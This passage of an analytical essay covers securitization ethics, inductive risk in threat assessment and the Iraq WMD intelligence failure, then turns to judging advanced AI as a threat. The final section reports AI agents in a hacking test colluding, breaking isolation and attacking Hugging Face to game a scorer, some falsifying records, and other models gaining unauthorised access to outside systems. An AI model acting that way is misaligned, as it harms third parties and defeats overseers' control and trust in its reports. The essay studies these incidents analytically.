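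Vuori's account answers the charge that security talk merely persuades, because the change in rights is real even when the threat is not. Parliament can give a minister the right to seize land by voting that a neighbouring state is hostile, even if that state is not. Similarly, a wrongly convicted man is still a prisoner. But people also need to be able to say that the conviction was wrong, or that the threat was not real, and Vuori's account does not help with that.

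### Floyd's conditions for just securitization

Rita Floyd of the University of Birmingham has tried to work out when securitization is morally right. *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory, which covers when states may go to war, how they may fight and how they should end wars. Floyd asks when securitization may begin, how it may be carried out and how it should end. Her definition of securitization includes the use of exceptional measures as well as the acceptance of a claim that something is a threat.

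Her conditions for beginning are as follows:

1. There is an objective existential threat, which means a danger that is sufficiently likely to destroy the referent object or its essential character.
2. The referent object deserves protection because it helps to meet basic human needs.
3. Those who securitize sincerely intend to protect the referent object they have named.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
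5. Securitization has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than the alternatives.

Three more govern the measures themselves:

6. They address only the threat that justified them.
7. They are likely to be effective and do as little harm as possible.
8. Those who carry them out respect certain human rights.

The last three concern the return to ordinary politics:

9. Just securitization ends when the threat is gone, and unjust securitization ends at once.
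10. Leaders should ideally announce the end publicly and withdraw the special measures.
11. Where necessary, they take steps to repair the damage and prevent the issue from becoming a security matter again.

The second condition addresses which values deserve protection, a question Wolfers and Baldwin left open. The apartheid regime in South Africa would not qualify for protection because it denied most of the population its basic needs. The third condition rules out a minister who uses the pipeline as an excuse to enrich a construction company. The sixth rules out using the emergency powers to read journalists' letters.

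The first condition departs furthest from the Copenhagen School because it requires someone to decide whether the threat is real. Suppose forged documents convince the minister, after careful checks, that the neighbour plans to close the valve for good, when its cabinet has decided never to do so. Like Bao, the minister has good grounds for a false belief. The minister's emergency measures are unjust if the condition requires a real threat, but they may be just if it requires only good evidence of one.

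Both standards are useful. A minister can act only on the available evidence, so blame should depend on warrant. A minister who is right only by luck, like Edith with her fortune-teller, deserves no credit. Whether the threat was real still matters to the landowners, who have a claim to compensation because they lost their fields for nothing.

It is easier to tell whether the condition is met for some kinds of danger than for others. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and doctors can count deaths from a disease. A hostile plan is harder to establish, as realists stress. Waiting for proof may leave too little time to act, and successful protection can remove the evidence that the threat was real. If the country builds its storage and the valve never closes, the neighbour may have given up a plan that could no longer work, or may never have had one.

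"Sufficiently likely" needs a figure, or at least a comparison, which should depend on how much could be lost. Floyd counts individuals among the possible referent objects, so a danger that could kill a few people may pass the first test. In such cases, the response has to be limited mainly by the conditions about harm, effectiveness and alternatives.

### When humanity is the referent object

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for securitization above the level of the state. The Cold War was an example, since each side claimed to defend a way of life and many smaller conflicts became part of the larger one. In the most ambitious cases, the referent object is all of humanity.

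According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's summary, Buzan and Wæver thought that states and civilizations last better than humanity as referent objects, the things presented as needing protection. This may be because each state or civilization has a clear rival, which strengthens its members' sense of belonging together. Humanity has no such rival. It also has no parliament that could accept a claim made on its behalf, so the main audience for such claims is the most powerful states.

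The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why great powers so often fail to respond to common dangers. Its abstract, reproduced in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing ways of presenting such a danger. "Humanity securitization" presents it as a reason for states to restrain themselves in order to protect everyone, while "national securitization" presents it as a reason for each state to protect itself from the others. Sears argued that great powers can agree when the first prevails, but that they remain rivals when they fear one another more than the common danger.

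*Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases from his study and describes four as successful or partly successful.

| Successful or partly successful | Unsuccessful when Sears wrote |
|---|---|
| The ozone hole | International control of atomic energy |
| Nuclear winter | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Global warming |
| Biological weapons | The climate emergency |
| | Biodiversity loss |
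| | Artificial intelligence |

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Sears examined three cases in detail: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014. He attributed the outcomes to the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of those making security claims inside each country, and political leaders' beliefs about threats.

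Atomic energy fits his explanation well. Leading scientists and some politicians wanted international control of the new technology, which the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan in 1946. But the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not give up building its own until the Americans gave up theirs, and the plan failed. Each government saw falling behind the other as the more pressing danger.

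### How much the ten cases prove

The count of successes depends on some debatable choices. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests that Sears could have included limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a good example of cooperation. Moving biological weapons to the failures would leave three successes in ten, while adding the missile agreement to the original list would make five in eleven. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) is stricter and finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. Several of the ten cases also overlap, since three directly concern nuclear weapons and two the climate.

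Sears's definition of failure raises a further problem. He says macrosecuritization fails when states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". To apply this test, a scholar has to know that there was a danger and how large it was. Sears therefore needed the judgement about real threats that the Copenhagen School had set aside. This judgement is easy to make about nuclear weapons, but where experts dispute the danger, they will also dispute whether a weak response was a failure.

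Explanations other than his are also possible. Replacing chlorofluorocarbons cost less than replacing fossil fuels would, and this difference might explain why states did more about the ozone layer than about the climate, even without any contest between narratives. National rhetoric may also result from failed cooperation rather than cause it, since leaders who have already concluded that a rival will never cooperate have good reason to speak of national survival.

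*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears and adds the problem of timing. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed about whether the atomic bomb endangered humanity when scientists invented it. President Truman was only half persuaded that international control was needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, governments relied on the bomb to prevent major wars, and it had become hard to give up.

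The benefits also come sooner than most of the harm. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year. The chance is then about 4 percent over a leader's four-year term, but 63 percent over a century. Each leader may find the risk acceptable and pass it on to the next. According to the summary, surveys show that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as distant and beyond their control. An audience can therefore believe that a threat is existential and still not demand exceptional measures.

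National and human security do not always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. The United States ended its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and this also made the rest of the world safer. Sears's contrast applies best when a state expects an advantage from a dangerous technology. When the technology would mainly help weaker enemies, national self-interest may favour restraint.

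Success could also bring dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. A state that claims to act for human survival can ask for exceptional powers over people who never elected its leaders and may have no higher authority to appeal to. Sears himself raised part of this problem in a conversation that Belfield recounts. He asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and worried that scholars concerned with the far future might overlook indigenous societies that already face the threat of genocide and disappearance.

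## How much evidence a threat claim needs

A government that applies Floyd's standard of a "sufficiently likely" danger can mistake something harmless for a threat or overlook a real one, wherever it sets the threshold.

In the spring of 1973 Egyptian forces massed near the Suez Canal, and Israel called up reservists at considerable expense, but no attack came. When the forces massed again that autumn, Israel's head of military intelligence thought war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) attributes the surprise to a misreading of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Sadat wanted enough of a war to convince Israel that the status quo could not last and to bring in the United States as a broker, and he did not need a great victory for that.

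A government that mobilises at every troop movement will miss few attacks, but it will waste money and frighten its neighbours. If it waits for proof instead, it will seldom mobilise needlessly but may enter a war half prepared. Changing how much evidence it requires reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so it needs better evidence to reduce both.

### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can set such a standard without making an ethical judgement. His argument has four steps:

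1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

People should demand a high probability before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but a lower one is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they tested the first atomic bomb, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

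The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that, for Hempel, values help to decide how much evidence is enough but are not evidence themselves. A minister who dreads an invasion has a reason to act on weaker signs of one, but the dread does not make an invasion more likely.

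Wavell objected that Rudner had shown this only for applied science, where people use hypotheses for social or medical purposes, and not for the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. Threat assessment is applied work, so Rudner's argument still covers intelligence analysts even if Wavell is right.

### Jeffrey's reply and Douglas's answer

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step, arguing that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose tests give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should state the probability and let the vet and the doctor decide for themselves.

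Rudner had anticipated this reply. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including that one. He seems right about private belief, since someone can be 90 percent confident of rain without accepting a theory about their own confidence. But an agency has to put a figure in writing, and someone must decide that it is good enough to send to a minister. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion on similar practical grounds, based on how advisers have to communicate their results.

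Douglas replies that scientists make value judgments before they have any probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation of industry, while calling them all harmless puts public health at risk. Regulators who see only the final count cannot tell how the pathologists classified the doubtful slides.

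Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly between the groups. It could not fully work here because the livers of the rats on the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise.

Douglas shows that experts cannot leave every value judgement to the people they advise. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth approximating, because otherwise the same value may count twice. Suppose an analyst reads doubtful photographs as signs of an attack because missing one would be terrible. If the minister then acts on a low probability for the same reason, the government is more cautious than either intended. The analyst can avoid this by reading the photographs both ways and reporting both probabilities, say 12 percent and 20 percent. This would also meet Rudner's demand that scientists be precise about the value judgements they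 make.

### The same evidence, two decisions

Suppose 5 percent of troop movements of a certain kind are preparations for an attack. A warning sign, such as the sudden cancellation of officers' leave, appears in 80 percent of real threats and 20 percent of harmless movements. For 1,000 such movements, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 40 | 10 | 50 |
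| Harmless cases | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All cases | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The sign raises the chance of a real threat from 5 percent to about 17 percent (40 in 230). A government that responded every time it saw the sign would catch 40 of the 50 real threats, but 190 of its 230 alarms would be false. Most of the alarms would be false even though the sign is fairly good, because most of the troop movements are harmless.

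A government is considering a measure that costs 2 units and would halve the expected harm from an attack. The defence minister values the harm of an attack at 100 units, and the finance minister values it at 20. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the defence minister expects the measure to prevent 50*p* units of harm, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 4 percent. The finance minister expects it to prevent only 10*p* units, so he or she considers it worthwhile only when *p* is above 20 percent. If the ministers agree about all the evidence and both put *p* at 17 percent, the defence minister will want to act and the finance minister will not.

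More evidence can end the dispute without changing what either minister values. A second sign, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise the probability to 46 percent, and both would act. If the first sign is missing, the probability falls to 1.3 percent, and neither would act. The defence minister would have acted at 5 percent anyway, so the first sign changes her decision only if it is missing. The finance minister's decision stays the same whether or not that single sign appears.

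### When the measure itself creates danger

So far we have assumed that the measure's only downside is its financial cost. But many security measures also provoke the people they are aimed at, as we would expect from the security dilemma. Suppose the measure frightens 10 percent of harmless neighbours into the attack it was meant to prevent.

| Value placed on the harm | Acting pays above (safe measure) | Acting pays above (provocative measure) |
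|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 33% |
| 100 | 4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 16.7% |

The defence minister's threshold rises from 4 percent to 20, so she should no longer act on a 17 percent chance. In the last rows, if the measure is safe, a large enough catastrophe justifies acting on almost any probability. But if the measure can cause the same catastrophe, the threshold never falls below one in six, however large the harm, because the harm from provoking the catastrophe grows along with the harm from failing to prevent it. The claim that too much is at stake to wait for evidence can therefore justify building shelters, but it is a poor argument for starting a war.

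### A missed threat in 1990

American intelligence agencies made both kinds of error about Iraq's weapons, and the first helped to cause the second. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* reports that after the 1991 war they learned Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. President George W. Bush appointed the commission to investigate the later error.

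The mistake did less harm than it might have, because the war had begun for another reason. A nuclear-armed Iraq might have deterred the coalition that freed Kuwait. Analysts learned from the discovery that Saddam Hussein could hide a large programme from them, and that their failure to see one was little proof that none existed.

### What analysts judged in 2002

In October 2002, as war approached, US intelligence agencies set out their joint view in the National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They wrote it in great haste, at Congress's insistence, and attached levels of confidence to their main judgements.

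| Confidence | Judgement |
|---|---|
| High | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons and forbidden missiles |
| High | It is continuing its weapons programmes, and expanding some of them |
| High | The agencies are not detecting parts of these programmes |
| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of obtaining enough fissile material |
| Moderate | It has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 |
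| Low | When Saddam would use such weapons |
| Low | Whether he would attack the United States in secret |
| Low | Whether, in desperation, he would share such weapons with al-Qaeda |

The agencies estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, though they admitted that they had little specific information about it. They also disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme and its drones. Most thought that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the technical experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, though it agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought there was not enough evidence to show that the programme was comprehensive. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

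The classified text opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The published version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued", which presented a judgement as fact. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later marked the words that the public version left out.

### What investigators found

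The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons afterwards, found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. The tubes were most likely parts for conventional rockets. Kerr reported in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* that Charles Duelfer, who directed the final stage of the search, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles after the 1991 war. The agencies had been right about the range of Iraq's missiles, but most of their other judgements were wrong.

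The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts saw only summaries of summaries of what he said. According to the WMD Commission, the analysts relied on him too much because his stories matched what they already believed. Some people in the intelligence agencies had serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell about them.

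### Jervis's diagnosis

Jervis studied the intelligence failure over Iraq, first for the American government and later for his own book. He argues that the analysts went wrong mainly because their conclusion was so plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme and was obstructing inspectors even though this risked his overthrow. Almost nobody, including opponents of the war, suggested that he had given up the weapons but wanted Iran and his own subjects to think he still had them, which now seems to be the truth. Some of the details would have sounded absurd. For example, Iraqi scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him.

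Jervis thinks the analysts erred by overlooking how much of their confidence came from this background rather than from new evidence. He compares their case to one that would win a civil suit but not a criminal trial. He identifies several faults that made them surer than they should have been.

One mistake was to count evidence that fitted both a nuclear purpose and an ordinary one. United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes even for ordinary rockets, and it used front companies even for legitimate goods. Like the neighbour's assurance that its troops were only on exercise, Iraq's use of intermediaries to buy the tubes should not have changed the estimate, even though it seemed to point to a secret nuclear purpose.

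The analysts also treated Iraqi deception as a fact rather than a hypothesis. When searches turned up nothing, they concluded that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. The WMD Commission says the analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof by asking for evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Jervis thinks they overlearned the lesson of 1991, as people often do after a painful mistake.

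Finally, they neglected the absence of evidence that active weapons programmes should have produced. Iraq was seeking tubes, but there was little sign that it was seeking the other parts centrifuges need. American agencies questioned Iraqi scientists around the world and learned almost nothing about current programmes. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had told interviewers after defecting in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks. His testimony seems to have had little influence, and Jervis cannot explain why.

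Many people blame politics instead. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), published by FPRI, an American research institute, records the charge that White House pressure led intelligence leaders to inflate the threat. The WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and Jervis largely agrees. Foreign intelligence services reached the same conclusion about the threat as the American agencies, even in countries that opposed the war. The American agencies also resisted strong pressure to conclude that Saddam and al-Qaeda were allied, which they would hardly have done if they had simply been trying to please the White House. Jervis does grant that the political atmosphere encouraged certainty and discouraged second thoughts.

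Politics probably affected the intelligence on Iraq most in the last months before the war. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no forbidden weapons programmes, yet neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates. Jervis (2017) still finds this puzzling in *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of the British inquiry into the war. He suspects that American intelligence officers had realised war was coming whatever they wrote.

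Suppose an analyst began with an 85 percent probability that Iraq had the weapons, and thought that inspectors had a 50 percent chance of finding them by then if they existed. When the inspectors found nothing, the analyst should have lowered the estimate to about 74 percent. If the analyst had instead given the inspectors an 80 percent chance, the estimate should have dropped to 53 percent.

Jervis thinks that even faultless analysis would have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction, only with less certainty. The WMD Commission thinks that the agencies should have come much closer to the truth. Jervis is more convincing about October 2002, when no inspectors had been in Iraq for almost four years. He is less convincing about March 2003, because by then analysts had new evidence, all of which suggested that Iraq did not have the weapons.

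### From the weapons to the war

Even a correct estimate that Iraq had chemical weapons would not have shown that invading was wise. U.S. intelligence agencies thought Saddam was avoiding attacks on the United States for the time being because he feared giving it a stronger reason for war, but would probably attempt them if he believed an invasion was about to destroy his regime. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) quotes Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer, as saying that this judgment reversed the administration's case for invasion.

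Invasion was therefore a provocative measure of the kind in the table above, although the agencies had little confidence in their judgements about what Saddam would do. Jervis writes that invading clearly increased the immediate risks. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, feared that Saddam might later give weapons to terrorists. The attacks of September 2001 had made them less willing to accept a small risk of disaster. Jervis doubts that better intelligence in 2002 would have changed Bush's mind. If Jervis is right, the dispute over the war was at least as much about the threshold for acting as about the evidence.

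### Why governments inflate threats

Threat inflation depends on how someone presents the evidence, so an honest mistake about a danger does not count. Blair's government told the public that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It did not explain that the report concerned short-range battlefield weapons. These could not have reached most of the region, and Jervis thinks they pointed to a defensive purpose.

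Chaim Kaufmann, an American political scientist, asked in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) why open debate had not exposed such claims. He answered that the White House controlled the secret intelligence and could release the parts that helped its case. He also pointed to presidents' special authority in foreign affairs and to the crisis atmosphere after September 2001, which made critics easier to dismiss. His account is better at explaining why exaggeration succeeded than why leaders exaggerated.

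Jervis also argues that leaders who need the support of legislatures and allies have to oversell their policies, because a policy wins support most easily when every consideration seems to favour it. They want to believe this themselves too, because it spares them a painful choice. In 2002 the Bush administration's supporters could hold that Saddam was impossible to deter, that he was close to terrorists, that the war would be cheap and that rebuilding Iraq would be easy, although there was no reason why all four should be true together.

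Career incentives also push officials toward caution. An official who dismissed a warning before an attack may face a public inquiry, while one who backed a needless precaution seldom does. But this incentive doesn't explain everything, since Israeli intelligence played down the danger of an attack in 1973, as did American intelligence in 1990. Jervis warns that famous failures, like Katzenstein's list of surprises, cannot show how often officials miss real threats or act on false ones.

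People who act on a small probability are not inflating the threat if they say the probability is small. The defence minister who wants to act at 5 percent can tell parliament that an attack is unlikely but would be terrible. If she says instead that an attack is coming, she has presented a value judgement as a fact, and the finance minister can no longer tell what they disagree about.

### The one percent doctrine

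In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported how Vice President Dick Cheney responded in November 2001 to learning that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

The remark is partly right, because a nuclear explosion in a city would be so destructive that even a 1 percent chance of one justifies a great deal of effort. If the harm is 10,000 units and a measure would halve it, then at a 1 percent chance the measure reduces the expected harm by 50 units. That is ample reason to question the scientists and guard nuclear material.

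But if the attack were certain, the same measure would be worth 5,000 units. A government that followed Cheney's rule would therefore pay 1,000 units for it, twenty times its expected benefit. It would also have to treat every other danger with a 1 percent chance the same way, and would soon run out of money.

The rule can require contradictory actions when the response is also dangerous. It required removing Saddam if there was at least a 1 percent chance that he would give weapons to terrorists in peacetime, but it also required leaving him alone if there was at least a 1 percent chance that an invasion would drive him to do so. Someone who applies the rule to only one of these dangers has decided in advance whether to invade.

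### What counterterrorism would have to prevent

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart took the opposite approach in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They asked how many attacks there would have to be for American security spending to be worth its cost, which let them avoid guessing how likely terrorism was. Annual spending on homeland security had risen by about $75 billion since 2001. They assumed that the new measures removed 45 percent of the risk, which they considered generous. If each attack did about $100 million in damage, on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, the spending would break even only if there were otherwise 1,667 successful attacks a year, or more than four a day.

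That figure is striking partly because the attack is small. The same formula gives very different answers for larger ones.

| Damage from one attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 2001 | 5 every six years |
| $5 trillion, such as a nuclear explosion in a major city | 1 every 30 years |

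For conventional attacks their conclusion holds up well, since the United States had experienced nothing like these numbers. The spending may have deterred some attacks without anyone noticing, but it would have to have deterred a great many to overturn the conclusion. The last row is harder to assess. A 3 percent yearly chance of nuclear terrorism seems far too high to most people, but past cases can't establish the figure. Even so, the row supports only measures that make a nuclear attack less likely, and much of the $75 billion went to other things.

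Mueller and Stewart can put a monetary value on fear and on the political upheaval that follows an attack, which some critics would say the damage figures leave out. Anyone who thinks the spending was justified then has to say how high that value is. The main merit of their method is that it makes a disagreement about values visible, even to people who reject their conclusion.

### Precaution and irreversible harm

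Supporters of precaution think such calculations are least reliable where they matter most. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle is modest if taken literally, because full certainty is never available. Stronger versions require the people responsible for a risky activity to show that it is safe.

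Sunstein, who described probability neglect, objects that strong precaution forbids everything, because measures against one danger usually create another. Banning a pesticide may spread malaria, for example. Someone who looks only at the pesticide will miss this, and Cheney's rule likewise seems clear only to someone who looks at one danger.

The most cautious form of precaution is what statisticians call minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey described it as acting as if nature were a malevolent opponent. He thought it too cautious as a general rule but sensible on some occasions, and complained that nobody had explained which ones.

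The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed an answer in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapting conditions from John Rawls. The precautionary principle is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face disaster if they chose another option. The possible disasters must also be realistic, because otherwise people could block any action by imagining one. Protecting the ozone layer arguably met these conditions, since the cost was bearable. Invading Iraq did not, because the supposedly cautious option could itself end in disaster.

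A less demanding defence of precaution still uses probabilities. If a harm is irreversible, a government that waits for better evidence may learn the truth too late to use it. Suppose the defence minister puts the chance of a threat at 3 percent, below her threshold of 4. The measure is available only now, but she can cancel it in a year, when the truth will be known, and recover half of its cost of 2 units. The measure then costs her 1 unit if the threat is not real and 2 if it is. This option lowers her threshold from 4 percent to about 2, so she should start the measure, and she can justify doing so without exaggerating either the danger or the harm.

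The same reasoning favours delay when the measure itself cannot be undone. Britain and the United States could have let the inspections continue in 2003 and invaded later, but they could not reverse an invasion. Waiting had drawbacks too. The troops were already in the Gulf with hot weather approaching, political support for a war would have been hard to sustain, and Saddam did plan to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. Jervis adds that no number of inspections could have proved that Iraq had disarmed. But the two governments only needed to know whether the probability that Iraq was still armed remained high enough for a war to make sense, and they would have learned more about that from a few more months of searching.

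## Judging whether advanced AI systems are a threat

Foreign analysts read Saddam Hussein's intentions badly, but people disagree about whether advanced AI systems have intentions at all. These systems are general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train on vast amounts of text and code. Many now work as agents, using software tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

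### Does a threat need an intention?

National security officials commonly judge a threat by multiplying intent by capability. By this test, a neighbouring state is not a threat if it has weapons but no wish to attack, or if it wants to attack but has no weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report for policymakers, includes the test in a larger formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat do damage, such as badly secured software, and consequence means the damage itself.

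Taken literally, the formula assigns zero threat, and therefore zero risk, to an AI system without intentions, however capable the system and however weak the defences. Baldwin avoided this problem for earthquakes, which also have no intentions, by defining security in terms of the probability of damage from any source. He was not writing about AI, but his definition implies that an AI system can make people less secure by malfunctioning, by obeying a criminal or by pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

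The Federation of American Scientists draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine and spread faster than operators can contain them, even when no one is malicious or careless. It considers control alongside capability and intent, since a system that people cannot predict, monitor or stop may be dangerous whatever its aims.

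Intentions still matter, because things that pursue aims respond to obstacles. Unlike an earthquake, which does not search for weak buildings, a burglar who finds the door locked will try the window. If an AI system keeps looking for ways around whatever blocks its goal, safety measures have to withstand something that adapts. This is true whether or not the system is conscious or wants anything in the human sense.

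Multiplying probabilities is also unreliable when threats adapt to defences. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI systems would act dangerously if they could, and that monitoring fails for 10 of every 100. If the two are unrelated, about 1 system in 100 will act dangerously without anyone noticing. But if the dangerous systems are the ones that evade monitoring, the number could be as high as 10. The Federation accepts that its formula is only a rule of thumb, partly for this reason.

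The Federation also sorts opinion about AI into three camps, which disagree about who the dangerous actor would be. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped and worries about the people who sell it or trust it too readily. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to electricity and worries about people and institutions that use it badly or maliciously. The "autonomous power" camp thinks AI systems may become actors themselves, with aims that conflict with human ones. The ordinary test of intent and capability suits the normal technology camp well, since it can be applied to the human user.

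### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), studied the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

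None of this amounts to hostility towards Hugging Face, but the attack on its systems was real. The motive matters mainly for predicting what such agents will do next. If OpenAI repairs the impossible tasks, it removes one reason for breaking in. But agents that will attack a stranger's computers for a better score may do something similar whenever an honest solution is hard to find. Wolfers's idea of "attack propensity", which he applied to states, fits this case better than "intent" because it concerns what an actor would do given the opportunity. According to The Decoder, METR, the evaluation organisation that employs Wijk and Cotra, wants inquiries into such incidents to examine this propensity by establishing whether agents deceived people, colluded or would have gone further in other circumstances.

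Some theorists expected this kind of behaviour, arguing that systems with very different goals may take similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because these steps help with almost any goal. The Federation of American Scientists notes that critics objected that the early demonstrations relied on artificial settings and showed what models could do rather than what they were likely to do unprompted. Part of this objection does not apply to the break-in, because nobody staged it and the victim was a real company. But it happened during a hacking test with many impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary office work.

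The evidence about motive also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they say these agents were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own records, although the examples found were small. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A long record of Sadat's private reasoning would have helped Israeli analysts in 1973, but they would still have had to judge whether it was complete and sincere.

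Other incidents involved different motives, or none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Similarly, a soldier who fires live rounds after an officer has told him they are blanks can kill someone without intending any harm.

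That excuse does not apply to Claude Mythos 5, another of the company's models, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its generally available models, so this is not the rate to expect in everyday use.

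### True and warranted beliefs about safety

In August 2026 Anthropic assessed the danger from misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into separate claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
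- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

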